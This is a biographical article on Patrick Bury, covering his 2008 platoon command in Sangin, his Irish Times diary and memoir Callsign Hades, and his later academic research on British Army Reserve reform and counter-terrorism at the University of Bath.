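# Patrick Bury: from British Army officer to security scholar at the University of Bath

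## Who is Patrick Bury, and what did he do in the British Army?

Patrick Bury is an Irish scholar of warfare and counter-terrorism and a former British Army officer. He is a Reader in Security, a rank just below professor. According to his University of Bath profile, he served as an infantry captain, worked as an analyst for NATO and then a private security firm, completed a doctorate at the University of Exeter in 2016 and joined Bath in 2017. In the spring and summer of 2008 he commanded a platoon in Sangin, a market town in southern Afghanistan. He wrote about his time there first in a diary for the Irish Times and then in a memoir, *Callsign Hades* (2010).

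A platoon is an infantry unit of about thirty soldiers, usually led by a lieutenant and divided into smaller sections. Several platoons make a company, and several companies make a battalion. For an operation, the army forms a battlegroup by adding gunners, engineers and any other support needed to one battalion. Operation Herrick was the British name for operations in Afghanistan from 2004. Troops rotated through it roughly every six months, and each rotation had a number, with Bury serving on Herrick 8.

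### Sangin before 2008

British troops had moved into Helmand, Sangin's province, in strength two years earlier. In January 2006 the Defence Secretary, John Reid, announced that 3,300 of them would go there for at least three years, and said they might leave without firing a shot. The Taliban, the Islamist movement that had ruled most of Afghanistan until 2001, attacked them soon after they arrived. The Royal Irish Regiment sent 112 men that year to reinforce a battalion of the Parachute Regiment, according to the military historian Richard Doherty (2009). His book on the 2008 tour, which was first suggested by the regiment's colonel, is admiring, and better on numbers and dates than on what went badly. According to the publisher's description of Bury's *Callsign Hades* on Apple Books, the Royal Irish and the paratroopers defended Sangin for six weeks against mounting attacks. The National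 Army Museum counts the fighting in Helmand among the fiercest of modern times.

The terrain partly explains this. Bury wrote in *Home from home is a ramshackle fortress in Afghanistan* that about 50,000 people lived in the town, most of them Pashtuns, the largest ethnic group in Afghanistan. To the west, the Helmand river watered a belt of tall crops, ditches and small canals that soldiers called the Green Zone. Vehicles could not cross it, and the Taliban knew its paths and had firing positions ready. The bazaar lay just east of the Green Zone and ran for a mile along Highway 611. British strategy was to enlarge the area safe enough for reconstruction, then hand its security to Afghan forces. A district centre where the governor had to live inside a military base was therefore an obvious but difficult place to try this. A blog post from Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (2012), put British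 deaths in Sangin at 100. US Marines had taken over there in 2010.

### From Wicklow to Ranger Company

Bury comes from County Wicklow, in the Republic of Ireland, so the British Army was a foreign army to him. In *Thoughts of a fighting Irishman as he serves the queen*, his first newspaper column, he wrote that almost every time he went home, people asked why he had joined. His answer was that soldiering is a calling. He studied at Maynooth and at King's College London before entering the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, where the army trains its officers. By his own account in *About Patrick*, a biography on his old blog, he won three prizes there: for overall academic performance, for war studies, and for defence and international affairs.

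He went from Sandhurst to the 1st Battalion of the Royal Irish Regiment, which recruited on both sides of the Irish border. On his first inspection of the soldiers' rooms, he found a Union Jack and an Irish tricolour hanging opposite each other, less than three feet apart. The battalion belonged to 16 Air Assault Brigade, whose infantry train to go into action by helicopter. He commanded 7 Platoon for two years, according to his last column in the Irish Times, *Their bravery is a credit to our island of Ireland*.

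The battalion trained in Kenya from September to November 2007. Doherty calls it the largest exercise the British had ever held there, with 900 people in the battlegroup. It mainly tested the battalion for war in general, and only one part was built around the coming mission, though the heat and hills suited preparation for Helmand. Bury described an attack that October in which 7 Platoon marched through the night, dropped off ammunition for the machine guns and then climbed straight up a granite mountain in about 50 degrees, each man carrying up to 30 kilograms. That winter, near Norwich in Norfolk, the company rehearsed life in a besieged base, with a mock mortar strike and a casualty playing an amputee. Both scenes come from Bury's *When basic training is anything but*. They also appear nearly word for word in Doherty's history, but Doherty was quoting Bury, who is therefore the only source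 for both.

The regiment relieved a Yorkshire battalion in Afghanistan on 25 March 2008, according to its website, Royal Irish. Most of the battalion then dispersed across Helmand in small teams to train and fight alongside the Afghan National Army. Three of these mentors later received the Conspicuous Gallantry Cross, Britain's second-highest decoration for bravery. The battalion instead detached Bury's company to the battlegroup of the 2nd Battalion, the Parachute Regiment (2 PARA), which held five forward bases in the Upper Sangin Valley, according to the airborne forces archive ParaData.

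This was Ranger Company, which the battalion built from its C Company and men borrowed from its other companies. Doherty gives its strength as about 130 to 140, or 180 once specialists from other units and from the US Marine Corps had joined. Major Graham Shannon commanded it. Its task was to operate with 2 PARA in Sangin and, as Bury described it, keep a security zone around the town. That meant leaving the base every day and walking into the Green Zone.

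### Patrol Base Armagh

On these patrols the soldiers most feared improvised explosive devices (IEDs), homemade bombs that the Taliban usually buried in roads or paths. Royal Irish soldiers who had also served in 2006 told Doherty that they had hardly met any on that tour. In 2008 IEDs were the main threat. Bury's publisher says that his company dealt with more than a hundred in six months and that 60 of them exploded on it. Those figures come from a book's sales description, but they fit the pattern in his dispatches.

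Bury's *On the third day our luck runs out as the rear tyre* is the clearest of these. The company had occupied a compound in the Green Zone to stop the Taliban from using the area to attack Afghan army checkpoints on Highway 611. The soldiers named it Patrol Base Armagh. Pieces of projectile lay around the compound because bomb-makers had been using it. The Taliban attacked on the first afternoon, and two platoons drove them off.

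The compound needed a clear track for its supplies, so a few days later Bury went out with a section to search one, with metal detectors in front and bayonets ready to probe anything suspicious. They took a very long time to cover 100 metres. Near a small bridge, a Ranger (the regiment's word for a private) opened an electrical box on a telegraph pole and saw something wrong. Bury went forward and found a taped-up detonation device in a plastic bag. As the Rangers searched nearby, they heard someone run off, and Bury thought it was probably the man who had been waiting to fire it. Another bomb turned up the next day just outside the base.

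On the third day a Land Rover drove over a bomb buried in the track, which needed nobody to watch for a target. The weight of the rear tyre closed an electrical circuit under the soil and set off about 20 kilograms of explosive. The blast threw the three-tonne vehicle through a wall three feet thick and hurled the crew into an orchard. They all survived, some with serious injuries and some with surprisingly light ones. In Bury's account, the details reach the operations room at Armagh by radio while a reaction force runs down the highway to collect the wounded, and he does not place himself at the scene. One of the crew was a Ranger Delaney from Dublin. In September the Irish Times' *Tributes to bravery and determination of Irish soldier* mentioned a Ranger Martin Delaney, from Lusk in County Dublin, who had narrowly escaped death from a roadside bomb in July. This is very probably the same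 explosion, which would date the Armagh episode to that month.

The next day, the commander of a different platoon spotted another explosive device on the supply route, and an American disposal team came to destroy it. The team had visited so often that the Irish soldiers knew its members by their first names. Morale dropped. The men renamed the base after their drill for finding bombs and pressed Bury on what they were doing there. He told them that no one had attacked the Afghan checkpoints since the Rangers arrived, that local people had praised their presence to officials, and that an irrigation project was on the way. Bury wrote that this quickly persuaded the Rangers, but there is no Ranger's account alongside his.

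*Taking a once hostile village out of the grip of the Taliban*, in the Irish Times, describes how Bury led 7 Platoon out at two in the morning to help seal off a village 700 metres from the base. He left two-thirds of the platoon on one set of rooftops under his sergeant and took a section to a bigger house, where they found about a kilogram of heroin. Afghan soldiers then searched the village in a couple of hours, much faster than the British could have done. Some days later the company learned of a bomb in an alley there, and a specialist team destroyed it. Bury took this as proof that friendly villagers kept soldiers alive.

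The theory did not always hold. The Irish Times' *Daisy chain of bombs hidden in sleepy village* describes another patrol, on which Bury was discussing mosque repairs with the mullah when a set of linked bombs went off among his men outside the village. Only the middle part exploded, and nobody was hurt. The firing wire ran back towards a compound, and the villagers said they knew nothing. Bury was furious but still agreed a price for the repairs. The next day, a local boy muttered a warning that stopped the lead section a few metres short of another device. The soldiers found five devices in ten hours that day before the Taliban ambushed them on the way home.

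### Sapwan Qala and the death of Justin Cupples

The platoon's longest recorded fight came on 24 June 2008. According to the Royal Irish account, *R IRISH battle the Taliban, Sapwan Qala*, 7 Platoon set out at three in the morning with C Company of 2 PARA to attack a Taliban stronghold in the Upper Sangin Valley. Helicopters landed the platoon under fire an hour later, in the second wave. On high ground, it joined the paratroopers' fire support group, whose heavier weapons cover the other soldiers. At daybreak a sharpshooter killed the group's commander, Warrant Officer Michael Williams, who had served for 22 years. The Ministry of Defence's *Warrant Officer Class 2 Michael Norman Williams and Private Joe John Whittaker* (2008) records his death.

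Taliban fire then pinned both platoons to the hill, and the fighting lasted thirteen hours. At one point a Royal Irish section went out under fire so that a helicopter could deliver supplies and evacuate casualties. At ten that night the force broke out and moved north to the landing site, with the Royal Irish 7 Platoon and the paratroopers' own 7 Platoon leading side by side. The Royal Irish section commander later received a Mention in Despatches, a formal commendation for gallantry, as did the leader of the Irish team mentoring an Afghan platoon on the same operation.

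Bury was probably there, since he commanded the platoon that summer. In his last column he also recalls watching a section commander from Belfast lead men through heavy fire to secure a landing site for a casualty, which sounds much like the same act. But he gives neither the place nor the date, and his name does not appear in the regiment's account. Soldiers on Herrick also took leave in the middle of a tour, so he may have been away that day.

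Bury had certainly gone by 4 September, when Second Lieutenant Ward commanded 7 Platoon. At ten past seven that morning, an IED killed Ranger Justin Cupples, aged 29, while the platoon was patrolling Sangin on foot. Cupples was born in the United States to Irish parents and had served in the US Navy before he settled in County Cavan and enlisted. He joined the platoon in September 2007, in time for Kenya. In the *Eulogy for Ranger Justin James Cupples*, his commanders describe a quiet, clever man who carried the platoon's radio and had learned enough Pashto that the platoon could often go out without an interpreter. Ward, who gave one of the tributes, had known him only a short time.

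Bury was back in England on other duties when the Irish Times asked him about Cupples, who had served under him for most of a year. Bury called him "a world-wise and interesting man" and praised his bravery. Bury's farewell column seems to have appeared the day after the explosion. In it he had written that handing over the platoon felt like desertion, and had imagined young Rangers sweeping the tracks of Sangin for bombs as his readers turned the page.

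### Ranks and dates

Bury was a lieutenant throughout the tour, and the newspaper still gave him that rank in September 2008. He was promoted to captain between then and March 2009, when Doherty's acknowledgements called him "Lieutenant (now Captain)". Booksellers who describe *Callsign Hades* as a captain's experiences are using his later rank.

The dates of his service are known only approximately. The publisher describes him as a young officer in the summer of 2006, when he was learning the infantry's trade in the Brecon Beacons, in Wales, so he had been commissioned by then. He commanded 7 Platoon for two years, and counting back from his return puts the start of that command at about the same time. He left the army after March 2009, when Doherty gave him his new rank. *Afghanistan* (Bury, 2010), a post for a political blog about American troops' difficulties in Sangin, identified him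 in its byline as a former captain by December 2010.

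## What did he write about the war, and what kind of evidence is it?

Bury's view of the war became more critical between his newspaper diary and his memoir. In his Irish Times column, "A Soldier's Diary", he cautiously defended the British mission. Within three weeks of the release of his memoir, *Callsign Hades*, in September 2010, he told another newspaper that the tour had achieved very little.

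### A Soldier's Diary

The column suited the army, which wanted a higher profile. Bury explained in the Irish Examiner's *Beginner's pluck* that he knew an editor at the Irish Times. He wrote whenever he had an hour off and found that it helped him deal with what he was seeing.

At least nine columns appeared. In the first he explained why he had joined, and in the second, a week later, he described the training in Kenya and Norfolk. *We disembark into a night of kerosene fumes* covered the flight out in March, three days of practice with live ammunition at Camp Bastion, a British base of some 4,000 troops in the desert, and the helicopter to Sangin. He then described the base there and the bazaar. Later columns covered the village search, the bombs around Patrol Base Armagh and the patrol that hit the linked bombs. The last was a farewell to 7 Platoon. A reader's letter dates one column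 to 1 August. The final two ran on consecutive days, probably 4 and 5 September. Bad communications stopped the series at least once, for a fortnight.

Bury wrote the columns almost entirely in the present tense, which makes them seem closer to events than they were. He was already in Helmand when the first one, which describes him boarding the plane, appeared. He was back in England by the time readers saw his account of the linked bombs.

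Somebody also edited the newspaper text. Doherty (2009) reprinted parts of the training column, apparently from Bury's own draft, because he calls the pieces "blogs" that later appeared in print. In Doherty's version, thirty men guard the base from its sangars (fortified sentry posts), another thirty are on patrol and thirty more are asleep. In the newspaper, "many" men guard "strong points" and an equal number are on patrol. The soldiers in Kenya "tabbed" (army slang for marching under a load) through the night in Doherty's book and "travelled" in the newspaper. An editor probably changed the slang for civilian readers. Someone may have removed the numbers for the same reason, or to avoid printing how many men guard a base.

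Bury's omissions matter more. In the nine columns, he reported no British deaths on the 2008 tour. He also didn't describe the fight at Sapwan Qala, except perhaps in one sentence of the farewell column. He was a serving officer, and his soldiers' families could buy the paper, so the omissions are understandable. But anyone who followed the tour only through the diary would have thought it safer than it was.

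### Why an Irishman serves

Bury wrote that he enlisted because he felt called by the infantry's "warrior tradition". He thought it attracted young men everywhere, especially in a society where male identity was in decline, and that Irishmen had answered the same call many times before. Those he served with had joined for self-worth, adventure and travel, but above all for comradeship. He admitted that serving the queen involved contradictions. The Union Jack and the tricolour in the soldiers' room represented them for him, but when he saw the two flags he knew he was in the right place. He wrote that he had never met anti-Irish hostility in the army, and that northerners and southerners teased each other much as people from Cork tease Dubliners.

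On 7 August the Irish Times printed a letter from Tom Cooper, who objected that the paper had introduced Bury as "an Irish soldier". Cooper wrote that Bury was an Irishman, but that Ireland had only one army and he was not in it. Two readers, O'Byrne and Reid, replied the next day in *Irishmen in British army uniforms*. They defended Bury as one of many Irishmen who had served in a neighbour's army, as Reid himself had.

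Tony Corrigan and Deane made better objections in letters under the same headline. Corrigan asked why Bury had not joined the Irish Army if he wanted so much to be an Irish soldier. Bury did not answer this directly in the diary, though he had written that he would love to serve his own country at some stage, and that many of his soldiers had come to the regiment from the Irish Defence Forces. Presumably the British Army offered him a war and the Irish Army did not, and he comes close to admitting this when he talks of warriors. Pallas, an Irish former sergeant in the British Army, took it that way. In *Irishmen in British uniforms*, he accused Bury of seeking adventure by helping to occupy another country. Pallas had entered the army as a conscript, served for 18 years and later returned his medals over Britain's conduct in Northern Ireland.

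Raymond Deane thought the quarrel about uniforms missed the point. He argued that Bury's diary was bound to be uncritical of the occupation because Bury was one of the occupiers, and that by printing it the Irish Times implied approval of a war that the United Nations had not approved. He was wrong about Bury's force, which the Security Council had authorised in December 2001. But he was largely right about the diary entries printed before his criticism, in which Bury wrote about fear and low morale but hardly at all about whether the mission made sense.

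Bury replied in the farewell column. He told readers of the Irish Times that it would take years to end the corruption in Helmand's administration, and that the authorities often released men caught working against the state because there were so few courts and prisons. He was dubious about the phrase "global war on terror", but he believed that the British presence made London's streets safer by making Helmand harder for terrorists to use, and he thought the same was true of the heroin trade. He accepted that readers might not consider this a just cause for an Irishman. His reply is candid, but he could not have learned whether London was safer from what his platoon saw in Sangin.

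The diary also had admirers. Irwin, another letter writer, called Bury perhaps one of the finest diarists in the history of war reporting. Doherty expected the columns to become classics and compared Bury to John Shipp, who fought in Nepal with one of the regiment's predecessors in 1816 and wrote about it.

### Callsign Hades

Simon & Schuster released the memoir on 2 September 2010, according to Apple Books. A call sign is the name a unit or person uses on the radio, and the publisher gives Bury's as Hades Four One. Hades is the underworld of Greek myth. Soldiers also use "call sign" for the group that shares the name, so the title can refer to both the platoon and its commander.

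The book's main story runs from March to September 2008, according to a wargamer's blog post, *War Library* (2012). Bury was still in training during the siege of 2006, and met its veterans when he joined the battalion. The publisher's description opens with that siege and never mentions 2008, so a quick reader could conclude that he fought in it.

Before that, the book covers Bury's background, his army training and his early difficulties as a young officer with 7 Platoon. That outline comes from an Apple Books customer review signed Max539, which is more useful than most of the praise. Max539 admired the combat scenes, the account of relations within the platoon and a sombre passage on bringing the dead home, but found the account of the first part of the deployment blurred and haphazard, perhaps because Bury's state of mind was too. The ending also disappointed Max539 because, after writing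 so much about his motives and morality, Bury mentions that he has left the army and says little more.

In a passage that his literary agency, MBA, put on its page for *Callsign Hades* (2011), apparently from the book, Bury explains that infantrymen learn to love the ground because every fold in it shelters them from bullets, rockets and mortars. IEDs take away that security, because the ditch that would save a man from an ambush may hide a bomb. *In the bazaar, suicide bombers are ready to spring out on us*, from his diary, describes a bomber blowing himself up near the patrol and 7 Platoon diving into an irrigation ditch without any chance to search it first.

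Bury was blunter about killing once he had left the army. In *We were proud of what we did, but achieved virtually nothing*, an article for the Independent, Bury (2010) recalled that he began the tour thinking of the enemy as young men like himself, but by the end he no longer cared. He described body parts landing on a roof after a suicide bombing, and the smell of blood mixed with explosive. The diary's account of what was probably the same attack instead describes black smoke and a flying leg. He also wrote that he saw a British sergeant-major shot in front of him at Sapwan Qala and felt lucky to have survived.

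His view of courage and leadership changed less. He wrote in the Independent that two of the 28 men in his platoon became battle-stress casualties, and that one of them was probably the bravest of all, because he was the most frightened and did not want to let his friends down. The farewell column also describes a 19-year-old from the Shankill, a Protestant district of Belfast, comforting an 18-year-old from Derry who is shaking with stress. Bury offered this as an example of tenderness between comrades, and Irish readers would have noticed where the two came from.

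Booksellers often quote the columnist Kevin Myers, who called the memoir "The first great book of the Afghan war". The Australian bookseller QBD prints his praise at length and credits it to the Irish Independent. Myers called it the best account of an Irish soldier at war since *Stand To*, F. C. Hitchcock's diary of the First World War trenches, and singled out what he saw as the paradoxes of an Irishman serving Britain. His phrase "first great book" was a judgment of quality, since other British memoirs of Helmand, such as *Danger Close* and *Immediate Response*, had come out in 2009. The Irish Examiner reported that the memoir was nominated for British Army Military Book of the Year. *War Library*, written by a wargamer who finished the memoir in two sittings, calls it superb.

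### One platoon's view

Bury told the Examiner that his memoir grew out of his diary columns, so agreement between the two adds little independent confirmation. In 2008 and again in 2010, he wrote that a soldier's eyeball was his best defence against IEDs. This is good evidence of what he believed, but the repetition is not further evidence that he was right.

They are still useful together. Bury wrote the diary before he knew how the tour would end, and three of its columns cover the journey, the base and the early patrols, roughly the parts of the memoir that Max539 found hazy. In the memoir he could express grief and doubt that a serving officer could hardly have put in a newspaper. But it has its own filters. Armies vet soldiers' memoirs for secrets, and authors censor themselves, as Kleinreesink (2014) examined in *Truth and (self) censorship in military memoirs*, a study of books from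 five countries. Publishers and others also shape them, which is why Woodward and Jenkings, in *Bringing War to Book*, treat the military memoir as a social product. In *Military Autobiographies*, Kleinreesink (2019) put soldiers who publish at only one in every 6,000 deployed.

Bury is a strong witness on his platoon. He knew which of his men had money troubles or failing marriages, and he can show how a patrol searched a track or how anger built up after a near miss. He is weaker on anything the platoon could not see. After the ambush that followed the linked bombs, his men crossed a canal and found blood at the Taliban firing positions. He told readers of the Irish Times that they had killed their enemy, but he mentions no bodies.

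It is even harder to learn from his writing what Afghans thought. The diary describes people in the bazaar as feeling safe when the patrol comes through, and villagers near Armagh as glad that the soldiers have arrived. But these people were talking to armed foreigners, usually through an interpreter. Bury knew this was a problem. He wrote that a local person could lose a hand or a head for talking to soldiers, and in *On the third day our luck runs out as the rear tyre* he noted that the Taliban had people watching every village meeting. By 2010 he thought that the soldiers' presence alone had sometimes made targets of the people they were there to defend.

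His verdict on the campaign needs the same care, since he commanded 28 of the more than 7,000 British troops in southern Afghanistan. He wrote in the Independent that Sangin needed 20 to 25 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants but had 250, including Americans, for 17,000 people. That is about 15 per 1,000, or roughly 90 to 175 soldiers too few. But in his diary he put the town's population at 50,000, which would mean 5 soldiers per 1,000 and a shortfall of at least 750. He may have been counting different areas, and he seems to have left out the Afghan soldiers and police who manned many of the checkpoints. He was probably right that there were too few troops. But he was there for five months, and judging whether more troops would have changed the result requires evidence from the whole district over several years.

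## How did he move from the army to academic research?

Bury left the army in 2009 or 2010. The University of Bath's *New book on the transformation of the British Army Reserve* gives his service as five years. The university does not name the private security firm he worked for or give dates for his work there and at NATO. He was doing fieldwork for his doctorate by January 2014, so he probably held both jobs in the three or four years before that.

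Bury had been a regular infantry officer, but for his doctorate he studied part-time soldiers, particularly drivers, mechanics and suppliers. Bath says that the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder of British social science, paid for the work. SWDTP's *Dr Patrick Bury* lists him as an alumnus of one of the council's doctoral training partnerships. Exeter's thesis record names only the Ministry of Defence and the army as funders. Both accounts are probably right, since a later article describes the wider research project as funded by the council and sponsored by the army.

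The army also had some influence over the research, although the thesis was still critical. Bury told the House of Commons Defence Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2021) that the army had asked him to study how reservists would take over much of its logistics. He and the army chose the units for his fieldwork together. According to Exeter's record for Bury (2016), the university then embargoed the thesis for two years because the Ministry of Defence had to approve the research before publication.

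Bury's supervisor was the sociologist Anthony King, who studies how soldiers fight and what holds them together. King was a long-standing adviser to the army and the Royal Marines, and worked for General Nick Carter in Kandahar in 2009–10, according to Fifteen Eighty Four's *Anthony King*. Carter later designed the army structure that Bury examined. In a later review of one of King's books, Bury called himself a "former soldier turned scholar" and wrote that King always taught him something new, even about a world he knew well.

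### Future Reserves 2020

The Army Reserve, called the Territorial Army until 2013, consists of part-time soldiers, most of whom have civilian jobs. For about twenty years the army had mainly used them as individuals to fill gaps in regular units. In July 2013 David Cameron's government published a plan, Future Reserves 2020, to enlarge the force from 19,000 trained soldiers to 30,000 and send whole companies of reservists on operations alongside regulars. The regular army would shrink from 102,000 to 82,000. Many of the cuts were to logistics units, which are expensive to keep in peacetime, and reservists would take over much of their work.

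Ministers had a reasonable case. An independent commission had found the reserves in "severe decline" in 2011. Coroners investigating the deaths of part-time soldiers in Iraq had exposed poor training and missing equipment, and the army had a legal duty to fix both. A think-tank report by two former special forces commanders, Richard Williams and Graeme Lamb, estimated that a reservist cost a fifth to a quarter as much as a regular. The United States had also relied heavily on its reserves in Iraq and Afghanistan. The government promised £1.8 billion over ten years for pay, recruitment, equipment and training.

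In *Reserve forces and the transformation of British military organisation* (2016), Edmunds, Dawes and colleagues considered the most important long-term reason for the change to be strategic. Bury and Sergio Catignani disagreed in *Future Reserves 2020, the British Army and the Politics of Military Innovation* (2019). They drew on 16 interviews with senior officers, officials and former ministers, and traced the plan largely to quarrels inside the Conservative Party and the army.

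In their account, the army had considered in 2008 whether to cut the reserve to between 8,000 and 24,000. Senior reserve officers feared for its survival and found allies among Conservative backbenchers, notably Julian Brazier, a former reservist. Cameron was governing in coalition with the Liberal Democrats and could not risk a revolt over defence cuts from the right of his own party. He conceded a review, and Brazier and Lamb sat on the commission that carried it out. In July 2011 the Defence Secretary, Liam Fox, announced the army cuts and the investment in reserves together, so that the investment seemed to make up for the cuts. General Sir Peter Wall, then head of the army, told the researchers that the expansion was "a finger in the wind thing".

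Wall had just lost a fifth of his regular soldiers, so he was hardly neutral. But Fox also told the researchers that the government had taken an enormous gamble with the numbers. The interviews are strong evidence that party politics explains when the reform came and why nobody tested it first. They are weaker evidence that the reserves did not need reforming, and the coroners' findings suggest that they did.

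Bury and Catignani used post-Fordism, an idea King had brought from industrial sociology, to explain the form of the plan. A post-Fordist firm keeps a small, highly skilled core, relies on a cheaper outer workforce, buys in other services and links its parts through networks. Henry Ford's factories, by contrast, had used mass labour to make standard products. In the British case, the regulars were the core, the reservists were the outer workforce, and a private company, Capita, took over recruitment.

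### A numbers game

Within a month of the plan's publication, leaked army reports showed that the reserve had shrunk by 5 per cent and was recruiting at half the rate it needed. In November 2013, 22 Conservative MPs supported a proposal to delay the army cuts until the reserve caught up. The Defence Secretary, Philip Hammond, met Brazier the night before the vote and agreed to an annual outside audit in return for Brazier's support. By July 2014 Brazier was minister for the reserves, and Bury and Catignani note that he became much keener on the plan once he was responsible for it.

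That October Carter, who had taken over from Wall, said that a reserve was "there for worst-case", although Hammond had promised to use reservists routinely. Carter was partly trying to reassure employers and potential recruits. The government's 2015 defence review also gave him a strategic reason, because it called for a division ready for high-intensity war, and regulars would have to supply most of it at short notice.

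The reserve had 27,070 trained soldiers by January 2018. But officials had changed the counting rules in 2014, which added 750, and again in 2016, when they began counting more than 2,000 soldiers who had finished only the first phase of training. Under the old rules the total would have been around 24,000, and the reserve would have achieved about half its planned growth. The Conservative MP and former defence minister Mark Francois (2017) was more favourable about the reserves in *Filling the Ranks*, where he titled his chapter on them "Solid Progress", though he titled the one on the recruiting contract "A Need for Plan B".

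A decade after the reform began, the Army Reserve made up about 30 per cent of Britain's land forces, according to Randell (2024). Reservists could still legally defer or avoid mobilisation, so the army could not be sure how many would come.

### What the reservists told him

For his own fieldwork, Bury studied the logistics units that had to make the plan work. Between January 2014 and August 2016 he observed units in the field five times and held 14 group and 13 individual interviews. He also ran a survey in spring 2015 and repeated it a year later. *The Changing Nature of Reserve Cohesion* (Bury, 2019) reports 427 responses in the first year and 258 in the second, from a force of about 4,600.

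In 2015 the army distributed the survey through the chain of command to about 1,500 people in 43 units, and a little over a quarter replied. Soldiers may answer cautiously when a questionnaire comes from their superiors, and the keenest may be the most likely to reply. Bury found the first sample statistically representative, but his test had one degree of freedom, so it compared the sample with the whole force on only one characteristic with two possible values. The second sample failed the test.

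He asked whether the army was recruiting the right people. It had begun offering new reservists £2,300 to join and former regulars up to £10,000. *Recruitment and Retention in British Army Reserve Logistics Units* (Bury, 2017) separated soldiers who had joined for institutional reasons, such as a wish to serve, from those who had joined for occupational ones, such as pay. The first group tended to plan longer careers. The second was less satisfied with every part of reserve life and deployed mainly to fulfil their contracts. Bury concluded that advertising these payments might attract people who would be harder to keep.

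The survey cannot establish this, though it is plausible. Soldiers who have come to dislike the reserve may remember joining for the money, and those who disliked it most had probably left before the survey. The UK Government's *RESCAS 2015 Statistical Report* (2015), a survey of reservists, found that 77 per cent were satisfied with service life. Only 62 per cent intended to stay for at least another year, which was a poor basis for enlarging the Army Reserve by more than half.

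His research tested his supervisor's ideas about cohesion. Cohesion is what keeps the members of a unit acting together under stress. The classical view, which goes back to a 1948 study by Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, is that soldiers fight for the friends beside them. King and others replied that training matters more in modern professional armies. Soldiers who have practised the same drills until they are automatic can work together even if they are not close, and they judge one another by competence.

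King had developed this argument from regular infantry. Reservists train on some evenings and weekends, and Bury found that friendship still held the logistics units together and underlay their discipline. But the units had come to rely less on drinking together, and soldiers cared more about matching the regulars' professional standards. His results limit the scope of King's theory without refuting it, because troops with so little time to train can hardly depend on training as full-time infantry do. None of the units had been on operations in the previous year, though, so he was studying cohesion without much of the stress it is supposed to withstand.

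In *Future Reserves 2020*, Bury (2018) used the survey data to examine whether the reform had made a difference. Soldiers rated their units' cohesion, readiness and morale fairly highly, and those who saw more cohesion tended to report better readiness and morale. But the ratings did not rise significantly over time, and confidence that the reform would increase military capability fell. The second sample was unrepresentative, so the fall may partly reflect who answered.

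### Soldiers he had served with

Bury and King also studied cohesion in a British platoon in Afghanistan. Their chapter, "A Profession of Love", appeared in *Frontline* (2015), which King edited. The title combines the two rival explanations of cohesion, professional competence and affection. King did not think the two were wholly separate. He had argued that intensive training also changes how soldiers relate to one another and gives good performance moral weight. On that view, affection in a professional platoon depends partly on doing the job well.

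Bury commanded only one platoon in Afghanistan, so the chapter is very probably about that platoon, which is also the subject of *Callsign Hades*. He knew things about it that no visiting sociologist could have learned. But he had also trained and led these men, so any finding that they were cohesive reflects well on him. Former Rangers may also speak more warmly to their old officer than they would to a stranger. King could question Bury's interpretation, but he had not led the platoon or lived with it. The best check would be for someone else to interview the men, especially those who had found the tour hardest.

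The same difficulty applies to *Barossa Night* (Bury, 2017), an article on cohesion among officers. Barossa was a battle in Spain in 1811 that Bury's own regiment, the Royal Irish Regiment, celebrates every year. He was more of an outsider among the reserve logisticians, and he could compare his impressions of them with a survey.

### Mission Improbable

In *The Transformation of the Army Reserve*, Bury (2016) judged the reform a "partial transformation". He expected many logistics units to struggle to provide what the army needed, but found that reservists were working better with regulars and had more professional opportunities. He kept this verdict in *Mission Improbable* (Bury, 2019), the book based on the thesis.

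The title plays on *Mission: Impossible*, and the milder word suits his argument that the reform was unlikely to succeed from the outset, though not impossible. He thought that reforms of Britain's reserves rarely turn out as their designers intend, because part-time soldiers have limited time. This reform also began as a political bargain that the army resisted.

In Wavell Room's *#WavellReviews ‘Mission Improbable’* (2020), a British Army reviewer who signed himself Chris praised the book's research and its account of why reservists serve, but found it dense, repetitive and short of recommendations. He thought that Bury had set out to record structural changes without judging them, yet in the book Bury blames politicians and the army for much of what went wrong. In another Wavell Room article (2021), a reservist of nearly fifteen years cited Bury and Catignani on departmental rivalry and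 said that many of the old problems remained. Brazier drew the opposite lesson from the reform's difficulties and, in a later paper, proposed enlarging the Army Reserve from about a third of the regular army's size to about 80 per cent.

### Evidence to MPs

In May 2021 the UK government published another plan, *Reserve Forces Review 2030*. The Defence Committee took evidence on it the following month from Bury and from Elisabeth Braw of the American Enterprise Institute, a think-tank in Washington.

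Bury said the earlier reform had produced mixed results. Money and political will had stopped the decline, and reservists now had much the same personal equipment as regulars, but the force had grown too slowly and too many trained people were leaving. He said the reform had also split the volunteers. Specialists with time to spare, many of them self-employed, had been able to move closer to the regular army, but those with ordinary jobs had not. He preferred the new plan, mainly because the government had developed it alongside its other defence reforms, but said it lacked detail. He also wanted the army to call up some of the roughly 30,000 former regulars who still had a duty to serve, simply to see who turned up.

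He was less careful with some figures. He said about 15,000 of 27,000 trained army reservists had completed their annual training in 2017, and suggested that perhaps two-thirds of the force was more or less ready. Those figures give 56 per cent, although he thought the number had probably risen since. When he suggested that younger people might be more willing to volunteer, the Scottish MP Martin Docherty-Hughes objected that volunteering was falling, especially in poorer communities. Bury replied that volunteering in general was outside his specialism.

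According to his Bath profile, parts of Bury's doctoral research entered British defence policy. This may well be true, since the army asked for the work and the ministry had to approve it. But Bath does not identify the policy, and Bury did not mention one to the committee. He told the MPs only that he had predicted the logistics units would take longer than planned to become fully capable, and that some had.

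## What does he do at Bath, and what does his research argue?

Bury has worked at the University of Bath since 2017. Much of his recent research uses theories of how people organise work to explain security organisations. He argues that Western counter-terrorism agencies rebuilt themselves along the lines of modern firms after 2001, and that Russia now hires saboteurs in Europe much as delivery companies hire riders through apps. He has also proposed that Britain conscript a small, carefully chosen group of young people.

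### Posts, fellowship and conference

Bury probably started at Bath as a lecturer, the usual entry rank, before becoming a Senior Lecturer and then a Reader. The university does not publish the dates of his promotions. His biographies differ mainly because other organisations copied them at different times. International Security Expo, a trade event, lists him as a Senior Lecturer with 20 years' experience, in sentences otherwise almost identical to those in his University of Bath profile, which now has "Reader" and "over 20 years". The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think-tank in London, also calls him a Reader, but in Warfare and Counter-Terrorism instead of Security. The older Expo text already mentions his research fellowship, so he must have become a Reader after the fellowship began.

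That fellowship is a Future Leaders Fellowship from UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research. The University of Bath (2025) puts it at £750,000 over four years. Bury uses it to study how counter-terrorism changed in North America and Europe between 2001 and 2025, and to run a programme that builds trust among practitioners. He held it by February 2022, and his profile still lists it. His papers cite different grant numbers in 2022 and 2024, so the funder has probably renewed it.

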